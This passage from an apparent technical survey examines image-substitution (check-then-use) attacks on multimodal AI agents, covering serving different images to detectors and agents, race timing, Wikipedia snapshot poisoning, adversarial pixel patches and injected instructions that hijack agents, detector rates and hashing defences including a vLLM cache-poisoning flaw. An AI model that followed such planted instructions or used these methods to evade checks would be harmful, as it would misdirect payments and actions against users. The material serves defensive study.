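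### Checking from the agent's own network

If an attacker has to recognise the agent, a defender could try to make the check's requests look like the agent's. For example, a company could run its injection detector on the agent's own network, so that the origin server has no obvious basis for sending the detector a different picture.

On a single campus network, Chen and colleagues compared a full Chrome browser with a simpler program that declared itself to be Chrome. Of the sites that served the full browser, 10.4 percent refused the simpler program. A detector that downloads images with a basic program may therefore receive something different from what an agent using a browser receives, even if both run on the same machine and network.

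Copying the agent's name does not solve the problem either. Chen and colleagues used Anthropic's real fetcher to request 180 pages that had refused their own client when it used the name Claude-User. The real fetcher used the same name but ran different software and connected from an address that Anthropic publishes as its own. It received 77 percent of the pages.

Matching every detail of the original fetch works much better against ordinary sites. When the researchers repeated a fetch with an identical browser on the same network within a minute or two, only 0.2 percent of sites refused it. So a check from the agent's network is a good guide to what the agent receives if it uses the same software, settings and declared name as the agent, and if the origin varies its replies only by client.

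An attacker can make the address return different images at different times, even if the requests look identical. If the attacker created the address for one company, every request is likely to come from that company or its suppliers, so the origin server doesn't need to identify the requester.

Many companies cannot make the two clients match because the model provider's servers download the picture, and the companies cannot run their own detectors on those servers.

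## When the change has to happen

An image swap works only if the system checks the harmless picture and then uses the malicious one. How hard the swap is to time depends on what the attacker controls. In the invoice example, suppose a moderation model downloads the scan and the model provider's servers download it again 1.7 seconds later.

A person who can only overwrite the file, such as another user of a shared host, may not know when either download will happen. In this blind race, they replace the scan and hope the change falls within the 1.7 seconds. If the company processes its invoices at two o'clock every night, the same person can exploit that predictable schedule by aiming for two o'clock. The owner of the origin can choose a picture for each request as it comes in, so they don't need to predict when the downloads will happen.

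In a blind race or on a predictable schedule, the attacker has to make a change within a certain window, so shortening the window makes the attack harder. An origin that answers each request separately doesn't have to change anything during the window. If it can tell the moderation model's request from the provider's, through selective serving or because one comes first, it can send them different scans however close together the requests are.

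### The chance of hitting the window

Some illustrative arithmetic shows how much the window matters. Suppose the attacker replaces the scan once, at a random moment in an hour, and an agent checks and uses the scan at an unrelated moment in the same hour. If the window lasts w seconds, the chance that the replacement falls inside it is

p = w / 3600

and the chance of at least one success over n independent visits is

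1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table uses two average windows that Lilienthal and Hong measured between an agent's tool calls, 1.7 seconds normally and 0.07 seconds after they shortened it. Success here means only that the malicious picture gets past the check and reaches the model.

| How the attacker times the change | 1.7-second window | 0.07-second window |
|---|---|---|
| At random, one visit | 0.05% | 0.002% |
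| At random, 1,000 visits | 38% | 2% |
| Aimed at the middle of the window, to within a second | 85% | 3.5% |
| The origin picks a picture at random for each request | 25% | 25% |
| The origin can tell the two requests apart | 100% | 100% |

The figures for an aimed change assume that the attacker may be up to a second early or late, with every error in that range equally likely. The change lands within a two-second range, so its chance of hitting the window is w / 2. If the attacker could be off by half an hour either way, the range would be an hour long and the chance would be the same as in the blind race. A schedule therefore helps an attacker only if they can predict it to within about the length of the window.

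An origin that picks one of the two pictures at random for each request has a one in four chance of success, because the check must get the harmless picture and the use must get the malicious one. This is far better than a blind race, even though the origin can't recognise either request, and shortening the window between the check and the use doesn't reduce its chances.

A blind race also exposes the attacker, because the malicious scan stays at the address after the single replacement and every later check in that hour receives it. Over 1,000 visits, about 500 checks would receive the malicious scan, and the attacker would have a 38 percent chance of getting it past the check even once. A decent checker would probably raise an alarm long before the 500th. With the shorter window, the risk of exposure is the same but the chance of success is 2 percent. An origin that can distinguish the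 requests can avoid serving the malicious scan to the check at all.

### Races in databases and files

One replacement an hour is a weak attack, because an attacker who makes changes more often will hit the window more often. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured this with database records in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*. Scripted agents read a record, paused for 0.05 or 0.3 seconds and then changed it. Meanwhile, other programs altered recently created records at random moments, each making about 20 changes a second. With one program running, a change fell inside the 0.05-second pause on at most 1.2 percent of attempts and inside the 0.3-second pause on 5 to 10.5 percent. With 16 programs running, the figures rose to 3 to 11 percent for the short pause and about 70 to 80 percent for the long one.

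The study also shows that testing with randomly timed changes can be misleading. One safeguard read the record a second time, just before writing, to confirm that the write was still safe. The second reading and the write together typically took less than half a millisecond. When other programs made their changes at random times, this safeguard let through an unsafe write on at most 0.2 percent of attempts. Zheng and colleagues then timed the change to fall exactly between the second reading and the write. In all 1,600 cases where the change made the write unsafe, the software wrote anyway.

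Another safeguard checked permission with a separate authorisation service before writing, much as a company might check an image with an outside moderation service. Under random timing, it allowed unsafe writes on at most 0.5 percent of attempts. When the researchers placed the changes between the permission check and the write, it failed in a fifth of the 1,600 cases. It did better than the repeated reading because the database still tested every condition except the permission at the moment of writing. When the database tested all the conditions and wrote in a single statement, there was no gap in which to place a change, and none of the 1,600 unsafe writes went through.

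Attackers can win races with far shorter windows. Naeem and Henry (2026), in *Taking Time Out of TOCTOU*, cite earlier measurements of the Unix race between `access` and `open`, in which baseline success rates ranged from about 0.00007 to 12 percent on four systems. In another file attack, the success rate rose above 90 percent after the attackers slowed the victim's path lookup with mazes of directories and synchronised their change with the victim's system calls.

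Naeem and Henry tested a flaw in runc, a program that sets up containers (the isolated environments in which much server software runs). The median window for the attack was at most 28 microseconds, yet the attack succeeded in 603 of 2,000 ordinary runs. They then used their testing tool, Chronos, to pause runc just before the use, wait for the attacker's change to finish and let runc continue. With the order of events fixed, the attack succeeded in all 100 runs.

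The owner of the server that hosts an image can come close to pausing the victim's program, a power that an attacker on a Unix machine normally lacks. The model cannot read the picture until the server replies, so the owner can delay the reply for as long as the downloader will wait and decide in the meantime what to send. Jiang and colleagues assume similar control over web pages, where the page's owner schedules small changes for the seconds in which an agent is planning its next action.

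Chronos exists because a lost race can make a vulnerable program look fixed, and a company testing its own agent could be misled in the same way. At the illustrative rate, a tester who swapped the image blindly would need about 6,300 visits for a 95 percent chance of seeing one success with a 1.7-second window, and about 154,000 with a 0.07-second window. If a tester shortens the window and then sees no success in a few hundred swaps, that is almost no evidence that the agent is fixed. A much better method is to use a test server that returns a different harmless picture to each of the two requests. If the model describes a picture that the check did not receive, the agent has the fault, and one run can be enough to show it.

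### Shortening the window with fused tools

The most direct attempt to shorten the window in agents is the August 2025 study by Lilienthal and Hong. They built their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, from AgentDojo, a test suite in which agents work with simulated bank accounts, Slack channels, travel bookings and office files. They kept 66 of the 97 tasks, removing those about prompt injection and those with fewer than two tool calls.

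They then checked the reference solution to each task by hand and labelled 56 of the 66 tasks vulnerable because an early call read something and a later call relied on it staying the same. For example, an agent may read a list of Slack channels and then post to one of them, but someone could change the channels in between. None of the tasks involves an image. The researchers did not attack the agents, so the benchmark measures how often what Bishop and Dilger call the programming condition occurs, but not how often an attacker could exploit it.

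Lilienthal and Hong tried three defences, using GPT-4o as the agent's model. The first rewrites the user's request, so a request to check whether a file exists and then open it becomes a request to open the file only if it exists at the time of access. The number of vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53, and no safe task became vulnerable. They suggest that the requests were too explicit for new wording to change the agent's choice of tools. Rewriting also cannot combine a check and a use into one step if the agent has only separate tools for them.

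The second defence is a monitor. GPT-4o reads the tool descriptions and lists the pairs of tools that could form a check and a use. The monitor follows the agent's calls and intervenes when the agent is about to complete a listed pair. It found 25 percent of the vulnerable sequences in the reference solutions, but only 14 percent of those in the agent's own plans. On a standard measure of how well a detector separates vulnerable from safe cases, it scored 0.62 and 0.57, where guessing scores 0.5. The researchers attribute these poor results to the monitor having information about the tools but not about the user's request.

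The third defence, tool fusing, replaces a listed pair with one tool that makes both calls. This removes most of the delay between the calls, because the model no longer interprets the first result before making the second call. In the Slack tasks, the average delay fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. With all three defences combined, the average across all 66 tasks fell by about 95 percent, from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds.

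This is a large reduction, but the software can fuse only the pairs that the monitor detects. If the monitor misses 86 percent of the vulnerable sequences in real plans, most windows keep their full length.

In one of the paper's logs, the agent has to find the channel where a colleague asked about a coffee mug and reply there. It lists the channels, reads the messages, picks a channel based on them and writes its reply. The monitor only then replaces the sending tool with a fused tool that lists the channels again and sends the message. The paper does not explain whether the fused tool compares the new list with the old one. If it doesn't, it shortens the time between its own two calls without shortening the time between the agent reading the messages and acting on them.

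Fusing steps into one tool works even less well for images. An agent that has to decide whether an invoice is genuine must look at the image after downloading it and before paying, and a fused tool would remove that step. A company could fuse the download with a check for hidden instructions, since neither needs the agent's model, but that check would not cover the copy the provider downloads separately.

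In the paper's main result, the three defences together reduced executed runs with vulnerabilities from 12 to 8 percent. The paper does not make clear how this fits with the 55 vulnerable plans, which are 83 percent of the 66 tasks. Twelve percent of 66 is about eight tasks, and 8 percent is about five. The 12 percent may count only the runs that the monitor flagged, since 14 percent of the 55 plans is also about eight. If so, the monitor flagged about three fewer tasks with the defences in place, and the true number of vulnerable runs might hardly have changed.

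*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) repeats the fall from 12 to 8 percent without explaining it. Only two of the 39 papers it surveys are mainly about TOCTOU, and Rashidi traces both to the same mistake: "authorization is checked once and trusted forever". Fusing two tools shortens the time the software relies on the check, but it does not tie the check to what the agent uses.

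### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Besides lapsed domains, Carlini and colleagues studied an attack they called frontrunning, which exploits the predictable schedule of Wikipedia's snapshots. Developers of language models often train on these official snapshots because Wikipedia forbids them to crawl the live site. Anyone can put false text into an article, but editors often remove it within minutes, so text added at a random time is unlikely to be there when the snapshot program copies the article. An attacker who adds it just before that moment can get it into the permanent snapshot, even if an editor restores the article soon afterwards.

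In this attack, the check is an editor's review, which comes after the change. The edit lasts only until an editor notices it, so the attacker has to make it shortly before the snapshot program reaches the article.

In 2022, English Wikipedia made a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked in parallel, each copying its share of the articles in order of their ID numbers, and the whole process took nearly a day. Wikimedia published the start time as it happened, and the pace changed little from one snapshot to the next. The researchers could therefore estimate the time tᵢ at which a program would copy article i as

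tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ′ − t₀′)

where t₀ is the start of the current snapshot and the marks (′) show the times from the previous one. If a program had copied an article nine hours into the last snapshot, it would probably copy it about nine hours into the next.

Wikipedia does not publish the time at which it copies each article, so the researchers reconstructed it from the edits included in the previous snapshot. Most of their predictions fell within about 30 minutes of the reconstructed times. Those times were themselves uncertain by up to 27 minutes on average, so the researchers assumed that an attacker could predict the true time to within an hour. That was often accurate enough, because about 32 percent of the reverted edits in 18 months of records had lasted for more than an hour. A prediction with an error of up to an hour would be almost useless against a window of 1.7 seconds.

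From these figures, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia's articles. The estimate is cautious in that they counted an edit only if it certainly came before the snapshot and allowed the attacker one attempt per article. It is generous in that they chose the best lead time with hindsight and ignored the bans and rate limits that would stop anyone from editing so many articles. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the median estimate was 8.2 percent. They made no edits and told Wikimedia about the weakness before publishing.

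One of their two proposed defences was for Wikipedia to copy its articles in random order, so that nobody could predict when a program would reach a particular one. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to revert an edit. If the copying were spread over 24 hours, an edit that lasted 2.5 hours would have a chance of 1 − 2.5/24, or about 89.5 percent, of missing the snapshot. The calculation is the same as for the blind race, with a day in place of the hour and the time the edit lasts in place of the window. The snapshot already took nearly a day, so the random order would have added little time.

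The remaining 10.5 percent can't be compared with the 6.5 percent that the attack was supposed to reach, because 6.5 percent is a deliberately low estimate and 10.5 percent comes from a simple average. The larger figure therefore doesn't show that the defence makes things worse. The paper gives no like-for-like figure for how much random order would help.

The other defence is to delay the release. Wikipedia could copy an article, hold the copy for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in that time. Extending the review period from five minutes to a day would let editors catch 90 percent of bad edits instead of 50 percent. An attacker could still choose articles that few people watch, or make changes that editors don't recognise as harmful. Random order is also vulnerable to an attacker with many accounts, who could keep restoring the edit after each reversion.

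### What helps an agent that must answer at once

An agent with only one invoice to read cannot randomize the order of its downloads, but a company can randomize when scheduled work starts, for example by beginning its nightly run at a random time between two and three o'clock. An attacker who can only overwrite the file then has to guess when the downloads will happen. This defense takes almost no effort, but it does not help if the attacker controls the timing. Someone who emails an invoice to an agent that reads new messages immediately has a good idea of when the downloads will happen.

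An agent that must answer at once cannot wait a day for a review, but it may be able to delay what it does after answering. The invoice agent could tell the clerk straight away what the scan contains and hold the payment until the next morning. The delay has to come after the model has read the scan and before the money leaves, so that someone has time to notice a problem. A delay between the moderation check and the provider's download would give the attacker more time to swap the image.

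The delay is useful only if someone uses it to check the same content that the model receives. Wikipedia's editors can see a malicious edit because they look at the same public page that the snapshot program copies. Nobody monitors a supplier's image address, and the origin can return the harmless scan if the clerk opens the address again, so the clerk has to review the copy that the model read.

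A shorter window is the only one of these measures an agent can use without waiting. It mainly stops attackers who can overwrite a file but do not control the server. To stop the server's owner, the company has to remove the second download and give the model the copy that the check approved.

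## What a substituted image can make an agent do

The attacker has to get the model to read an unchecked scan, and the new scan has to change what the agent does. It can do this with false facts, written instructions, or a pattern of pixels that steers the model.

### False facts, instructions and pixel patterns

Giving the agent false facts takes the least skill. If the attacker changes the account number on the invoice, the agent pays the wrong account while doing exactly what the clerk asked. The scan contains no instructions, so even a model that always ignored instructions from strangers would make the payment. A false price or product photo can mislead a shopping agent in the same way.

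In *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested five current agents, including OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5. They made image files that appear as one picture to a person with a suitable display and as a different picture to most software. In one test, Codex saw the attacker's email address where the person saw a different one, and it sent a budget document to the attacker. The attack succeeded in 95 to 100 percent of the 120 cases each agent faced. The cases included planted instructions as well as altered facts, so these rates don't measure the effect of altered facts alone.

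Written instructions are words in the picture, such as "send the payment to this other account", that the model treats as part of its task. In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) planted instructions in content that four web agents, including OpenAI's Operator, would come across. They worded the instructions as help with the user's task, for example as a system note recommending an extra step. The attacks succeeded 80 to 100 percent of the time across nine kinds of harm, from leaking passwords to switching on a camera. These success rates cover instructions in ordinary web text as well as in images.

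In *MIRAGE*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026) got much weaker results from written instructions. They put the attacker's chosen action in plain words in a small region of a web page. SeeAct, a web agent run with four open models, chose that action in 4 to 16 percent of tasks, and another agent, OpenClaw, chose it in 31 percent. Telling the agents to ignore their earlier instructions raised OpenClaw's figure, the highest, to 44 percent. The wording probably explains part of the gap, since a bare command is easier to recognise as out of place than a helpful note, but the two studies also used different agents and models.

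To make a pixel pattern, the attacker computes many small changes to an image that together push a particular model towards a chosen reply. The pattern contains no readable message, and a person may see only an ordinary photo with slight noise. Computing the changes usually requires white-box access, meaning a copy of the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their main models private, so the three 2026 experiments on pixel patterns described below all attacked open models, which anyone can download.

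### From picture to action

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, describe an agent as a model M, a parser P and an environment T. In slightly simplified notation, one step of the agent's work is

y = M(image, task, history)

a = P(y)

E′ = T(E, a)

The model processes the image and generates text y. The parser converts the text into a command a, and executing the command changes the environment from E to E′. For the invoice agent, y might be a sentence proposing a payment, while a would be the payment order and E′ would be the state of the bank account afterwards.

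An attack can fail at any of these stages. The model may overlook the malicious content or write something that the parser rejects. Even a valid command may fail because the wrong window is active or the bank refuses the payment. Attacks that use false facts are probably the least likely to fail, because the agent writes the same kind of command as it would for a genuine invoice, with a different number. A pixel pattern, by contrast, has to make the model produce text in the exact form the parser accepts.

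A high success rate at one stage of an attack can therefore be misleading. When Zhang and colleagues altered screenshots on a phone before the agent's software collected them, the attack worked in 19 or 20 of 20 trials on four of the five agents. The fifth, MobA, was immune because it sends the screenshot to the computer without saving a file on the phone. These trials added only a harmless sentence or icon to the screenshot, and counted as successes if the model recognised it. In a separate demonstration, the researchers followed one attack through to execution, and an agent called AppAgent ran a harmless command on the computer controlling the phone.

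### Making an agent run a command

Liu, Sun and colleagues measured a pixel pattern's effect at each stage. They placed a 700-by-500-pixel patch on web pages an agent would visit during an ordinary computer task. The patch was meant to make it open a terminal and run a damaging command, such as one that copies a private login key, deletes a folder or stops a VPN. They combined 15 such goals with two web pages and four ordinary tasks, which gave 120 cases for each of five open models.

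| Model | Generates the command as text | Software parses it as the attacker's action | Command takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89% | 67% | 56% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83% | 50% | 25% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 71% | 43% | 14% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79% | 50% | 7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| All 600 cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

Qwen3.5-4B accounts for 67 of the 122 complete successes, so the overall success rate of 20.3 percent is a poor estimate for any particular agent. UI-TARS produced the command every time but never carried it out, because in live runs it clicked in the wrong places or repeated actions. Aguvis often wrote explanations or malformed commands. EvoCUA kept inspecting the page without acting, and the two Qwen models sometimes went back to the user's task.

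The parser accounts for only part of the fall from 84.5 to 47 percent. The researchers describe the text figure as an offline measurement and the later ones as results from live runs, where page rendering, cropping and compression also altered the patch. The patch's success also depended on its position. In a separate control, it produced the command in 11 of 12 trials at the position it was made for and in none of 96 trials at eight other positions.

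The set-up favoured the attacker. The researchers made each patch with full access to the model it would attack, and they controlled the page layout. All the ordinary tasks required the agent to open a terminal, so the patch only had to change what the agent typed there. An invoice agent without a terminal couldn't run a terminal command.

### Changing what an agent chooses

Shopping agents were much easier to misdirect. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) altered one picture on a page, such as a product photo, so that the agent would choose the attacker's item over the one that best matched the user's request. They ran 2,250 tasks on 13 public websites and a test shop. They kept only tasks that the agent had completed correctly without the attack by choosing an item other than the attacker's, so every successful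 attack changed the agent's choice.

| Agent | Models | Browser clicks the attacker's item |
|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | LLaVA-v1.5, LLaVA-v1.6, MiniCPM-o, Phi-3-Vision, Qwen2-VL | 90.0% |
| WebVoyager | The same five | 85.4% |
| VisualWebArena, with a text outline of the page | CogVLM | 96.2% |
| VisualWebArena, with numbered marks on the screenshot | CogVLM | 95.8% |

On average, 91.9 percent of clicks went to the attacker's item. The figures count clicks that the browser carried out, so they already include losses at the earlier stages. With SeeAct, the researchers also let the agent finish its task, and it completed the purchase, booking or other choice of the attacker's item in 86.9 percent of runs. Most of the remaining failures came from pages that did not load, pop-ups or login requests. Listings for home services, which often had small pictures, were the hardest to attack, with 69 to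 80 percent of clicks going to the attacker's item.

This attack has to change the agent's behaviour less than the one in *AgentHijack*, because a shopping agent will click on some product anyway and the image only has to change which one. Success fell by only 2 to 8 percentage points when the item moved or had different neighbours, because the researchers had prepared the images for varied pages. The extreme sensitivity to position in *AgentHijack* therefore doesn't apply to pixel patterns in general.

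The attacker again had full access to the model while preparing the image. Images made for one model worked 81 to 94 percent of the time on closely related models, but only 4.5 to 24 percent of the time on models from other families. An attacker who doesn't know which model an agent uses would have a much lower success rate than the headline figure.

None of the defences Han and colleagues tried was satisfactory. Compressing the images reduced the attack's success to 75 percent, but the agents then failed about a tenth of the tasks they had previously completed. Adding strong random noise reduced it to 46 percent, but the agents failed about four in ten of those tasks. WebGuard, a tool that rates the risk of each action before the agent takes it, made no difference, presumably because clicking on a product looks harmless. Giving the items on the page random labels reduced the attack's success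 on retail tasks from 94 to 12 percent, but the agents could then complete only 16 percent of their normal tasks.

Dai and colleagues tested pixel patterns in regions of about 300 by 300 pixels that an advertiser or merchant might control. They used saved screenshots for 163 tasks from Mind2Web, a collection of tasks on real websites, and had full access to the models. SeeAct first describes its next action in words, then matches the description to an element on the page.

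| Agent and model | Text describes the attacker's action | Command names the right action and element |
|---|---|---|
| SeeAct, LLaVA-1.6 | 95.7% | 90.4% |
| SeeAct, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 95.0% | 70.2% |
| SeeAct, Phi-4-Multimodal | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| SeeAct, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 97.1% | 95.6% |
| OpenClaw, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Not separate | 98.5% |

With Llama, about a quarter of the attacks that had succeeded in the agent's text description failed when SeeAct matched that description to the page. The matching step also uses the page's code, which the attacker could not change. The scores measure the command the agent chose, not its effect on a website, so they cannot be compared with the executed clicks in Han and colleagues' study. Dai and colleagues list closed models as a limitation.

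They also showed 30 people pairs of screenshots, one with their image and one with an older attack, and asked which looked malicious. Participants picked the new image in only 22 of 300 comparisons. Because they had to choose one from each pair, this shows that the new image was less obvious than the older attacks, but not that people would miss it on its own.

### How often detectors catch such images

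*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 2,022 malicious and 948 harmless images. The malicious images came from six published attacks. Some of these add visible pop-ups or messages to a page, while others make changes that people can hardly see.

| Detector | Malicious images it flags | Harmless images it flags |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked whether the image is malicious | 38% | 0.2% |
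| LLaVA-1.5, trained for the task | 21% | 9% |
| JailGuard, which compares replies to altered copies | 7% | 5% |
| A classifier using image embeddings | 3% | 0.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5, without that training | 0% | 0% |
| All five, flagging an image if any one does | 50% | 14% |

Detection rates varied widely around the averages. The combined detector caught 84 to 100 percent of the screenshots with visible additions, but only 12 to 29 percent of the images with nearly invisible changes. GPT-4o alone caught at most 3 percent of the nearly invisible changes. Nobody ran these detectors on the images from the three 2026 attack studies, but the images from Han and colleagues and from Dai and colleagues are more like the ones the detectors mostly missed.

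*SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that looks for unusually smooth images and calls to action. It took 1.8 seconds per image, compared with 14.5 for GPT-4o. It caught 66 percent of attacks and wrongly flagged 9 percent of harmless images, but it caught only 13 percent of attacks in which the screenshot contained a subtly altered product photo.

Du and colleagues report that GPT-4o caught 55 percent of attacks in their tests, compared with 38 percent in WAInjectBench. Most of the difference comes from how the results were averaged. Du and colleagues gave each type of attack equal weight, while WAInjectBench gave each image equal weight and included 500 examples of an attack that GPT-4o never caught. SnapGuard's 66 percent should therefore be compared with the 55 percent rather than the 38 percent.

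False alarms add up over a long task. The combined detector in WAInjectBench flagged 17 percent of harmless screenshots. If its errors were independent, about 84 percent of tasks with ten harmless screenshots would set off at least one false alarm. Errors on similar screens are probably related, so the true figure may be lower, but a company would still find it hard to stop the agent at every alarm.

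Neither benchmark includes images whose only flaw is false information. For example, an invoice with a changed account number contains no suspicious instruction or unusual pixels, so these detectors have nothing to detect. Comparing the account number with the supplier's known bank details would be much more useful.

### What a second image adds

Substitution lets an attacker supply an ordinary picture for the check and a malicious one for the model, so the malicious image doesn't have to pass the check. Without substitution, the same image must both pass the check and mislead the model. These requirements can conflict, because large, clear instructions are easy for both the model and a detector to read.

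Let d be the share of malicious images that a detector catches, and a the chance that a malicious image makes the agent act as the attacker wants. If the images that escape the detector work as well as the others, a single image succeeds with probability

(1 − d) × a.

With two images, let s be the chance that the harmless one reaches the check and the malicious one reaches the model. If the harmless image always passes, the attack succeeds with probability

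s × a.

The second formula does not include the detector's catch rate, so a better detector does nothing to stop the attack. Substitution helps the attacker whenever s is greater than 1 − d.

Substitution helps an attacker most when the check is good at catching malicious images. GPT-4o caught 94 percent of the screenshots in one set of malicious pop-ups, emails and messages, so a single such image gets past it about 6 percent of the time. An origin that can tell requests for the check from requests for use gets the malicious image through every time, and one that picks an image at random for each request succeeds 25 percent of the time. But the combined detector missed 87 percent of the images from WebInject, an attack that makes nearly invisible changes. An attacker with such an image gains little from substitution, and serving images at random would work less often than always sending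 the malicious one.

Shen and colleagues showed that a good detector helps little when it receives the wrong picture. They took 100 sexual images that all six commercial moderation services they tested had flagged when given them directly, and put each in a file that showed the services a harmless picture but showed people the sexual one. None of the services flagged any of the files. The files exploited a difference in how software displays images. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes a related attack that uses resizing. In both attacks, the check and the viewer can receive the same file, so the attacker doesn't have to swap files.

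If no person or detector will see the substituted image, the attacker also doesn't have to keep it similar to the original, and can even cover the whole picture with written instructions. Han and colleagues tested attacks under different limits on how far the malicious image could differ from the original. On retail tasks, the success rate rose from 73 percent under the tightest limit to 99 percent under the loosest.

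The attacker still needs content that works on the model that reads the image. A server may be able to identify a provider's downloader but not which of the provider's models will read the image, and pixel patterns transfer poorly between unrelated models. Against a closed model, false facts or written instructions are probably a better choice. The results for Codex and Claude Code suggest that these can work very well.

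### No direct test yet

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have swapped a remote image after it was checked and before a multimodal agent used it. Rashidi lists two papers on TOCTOU in agents, one by Lilienthal and Hong and one by Jiang and colleagues, but neither tests such a swap. Several other experiments include part of the attack.

| Experiment | What differed | Was there an earlier check? | What the researchers measured |
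|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | A screenshot file changed before the agent's software collected it | No | Whether the model recognised the added content |
| Han and colleagues | The test browser replaced a picture on the page | No | Clicks and completed tasks |
| Shen and colleagues | One file showed people and software different pictures | Yes, by moderation services or the agent | Moderation verdicts and the agents' actions |
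| *A Whole New World* | A server sent agents a different page of text | No | Whether the agent followed the page's instructions |

The experiment by Han and colleagues comes closest to the second half of the attack. Their agents visited real websites, and the test browser replaced the site's own picture with a malicious one. A moderation model that had approved the original picture would not have changed what the agent received or clicked, because the agent's model responds to the image it is given and has no access to what another program downloaded a few seconds earlier.

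The combined attack is very likely to work on a system that downloads an image twice and does not compare the copies. Some agent software downloads images repeatedly, and Chen and colleagues showed that servers vary their replies by client. Each remaining step, from reading the picture to completing a purchase, has worked in at least one experiment.

The separate results do not give a success rate for the whole attack. Multiplying the 91.9 percent from Han and colleagues by the 100 percent for a server that recognises every request would be wrong, because Han and colleagues made their images for open models that read screenshots. An agent that sends an image address to OpenAI or Anthropic uses a closed model that receives the picture itself. The provider might also reuse a stored copy, so there may be no second download to exploit. All of these results come from laboratory tests or surveys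 of ordinary websites, so they do not show how often anyone attempts the attack.

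## Content hashing and what counts as the same image

Software that downloads an image twice can detect a swap by comparing the two copies. It doesn't have to keep the first copy, because a cryptographic hash is enough. This is a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the data changes. Let x be the data that the check examined and H a hash function such as SHA-256. The software calculates and stores

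h = H(x)

and accepts a later copy x′ only if

H(x′) = h.

Carlini and colleagues proposed that the publisher of an image dataset list a hash beside each web address, so that a program downloading the dataset can discard any image with a different hash. An agent's software can apply the same rule to a scanned invoice. If a moderation model approves the scan and the next download has a different account number, the hashes differ and the software refuses the new copy. Timing the swap or serving different images to different requesters doesn't help the attacker, because the rule compares only the data.

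To get a swapped image past a hash check, an attacker needs two different files with the same hash. An attacker who controls the origin server can choose both files, which is easier than matching a file someone else made. Even so, a brute-force search for such a pair under SHA-256 would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than anyone can make.

A match proves that x′ is the same data as x, but that data may still be unsafe. For example, an invoice that was forged from the start will pass every comparison.

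The software has to calculate h from the copy that was checked. If it sends the scan's address to a moderation service and downloads the scan separately to hash it, the two downloads may differ, and h may be the hash of a picture that the service never checked. The software also can't rely on a hash that arrives in the same message as the address, because a sender who plans to swap the picture can supply the hash of the malicious one.

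Hashing an image's address or caption doesn't protect against substitution, because both stay the same when the picture changes. The publishers of LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion image addresses, once released hashes that covered only the text of each address and caption, so Carlini and colleagues marked the dataset as unprotected.

The program that downloads the image last also has to check it against the hash. If the model provider's servers download the scan, a hash on the company's own machine is useless unless the provider checks its copy against that hash.

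### Bytes, pixels and appearance

An image file is a compressed description of a grid of coloured pixels, and software decodes the file to get the grid. Files with different bytes can decode to the same pixels, and grids with different pixels can look the same to a person. Software can therefore compare images by their bytes, their pixels or their appearance.

| What the software hashes | Changes it tolerates | Main weakness |
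|---|---|---|
| The file's bytes | None | It rejects harmless re-encoding |
| The decoded pixels | New metadata or lossless compression | Different software may decode the same file differently |
| The appearance, with a perceptual hash | Resizing, mild compression and other small changes | An attacker can make different pictures match |

A byte hash gives the same result on every machine, but a pixel hash may not. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) reports that the common image libraries OpenCV, Pillow and FFmpeg produce different pixel values from the same file. Some libraries use a faster but less exact calculation to turn JPEG data into pixels. If a moderation service and an agent use different libraries, they may compute different pixel hashes for the same file.

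Pixel hashes work better inside a single program that decodes every image the same way. But the hash has to include everything the program needs to turn the pixel values into a picture, and vLLM's hash left out some of this information.

### Two images with one hash in vLLM

vLLM uses a hash to recognise images that it has already processed, so that it can reuse the results from a cache. OSV's *vLLM has a Weakness in MultiModalHasher Image Hashing Implementation* (2025), a security advisory, explains that the hash covered the raw pixel values but left out the image's width, height and colour mode. The pixel values form one long list, row after row. An image of 30 by 100 pixels and one of 100 by 30 both have 3,000 pixels, so if their lists are identical, their hashes are too.

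The two pictures can look quite different. For example, if six pixels alternate between black and white, starting with black, rows of two make a black stripe beside a white one, while rows of three make a chequerboard.

Making two useful pictures this way would be hard, because the same list has to make sense at both widths. The advisory describes another gap that was probably easier to exploit. Some images store each pixel as a number that refers to a colour in a separate table, called a palette, and the hash left out the palette as well. Two images could therefore have the same numbers and hash but different colours. For example, one palette could hide the writing by giving it the same colour as the background.

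This fault, CVE-2025-46722, made image substitution possible without a second download. An attacker could send an image for vLLM to process and cache. If someone then sent a different image with the same hash, vLLM could reuse the attacker's cached result, and the model would not read the new image even if it had been checked. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-46722* describes this as poisoning the cache. Videos had the same problem.

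GitLab's *CVE-2025-46722* (2025) lists versions from 0.7.0 up to the fix in 0.9.0 as affected and rates the severity 4.2 out of 10. The score is based on a small loss of confidentiality and availability but no loss of integrity, meaning that the attacker cannot corrupt data. The integrity rating seems too low for an agent that makes payments, since a wrong cached image could change which account it pays.

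vLLM now hashes the original bytes of an image that it loads from a file. For an image already in memory, it hashes the colour mode, the palette and the pixel values together with their dimensions. One exception remains. If the program using vLLM has attached an ID of a particular type to the image, vLLM hashes the ID instead of the content. An ordinary downloaded file probably can't contain an ID of that type, so a stranger is unlikely to exploit this. However, a developer who reuses an ID for a new picture has the same problem as someone who hashes an address.

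### Perceptual hashes

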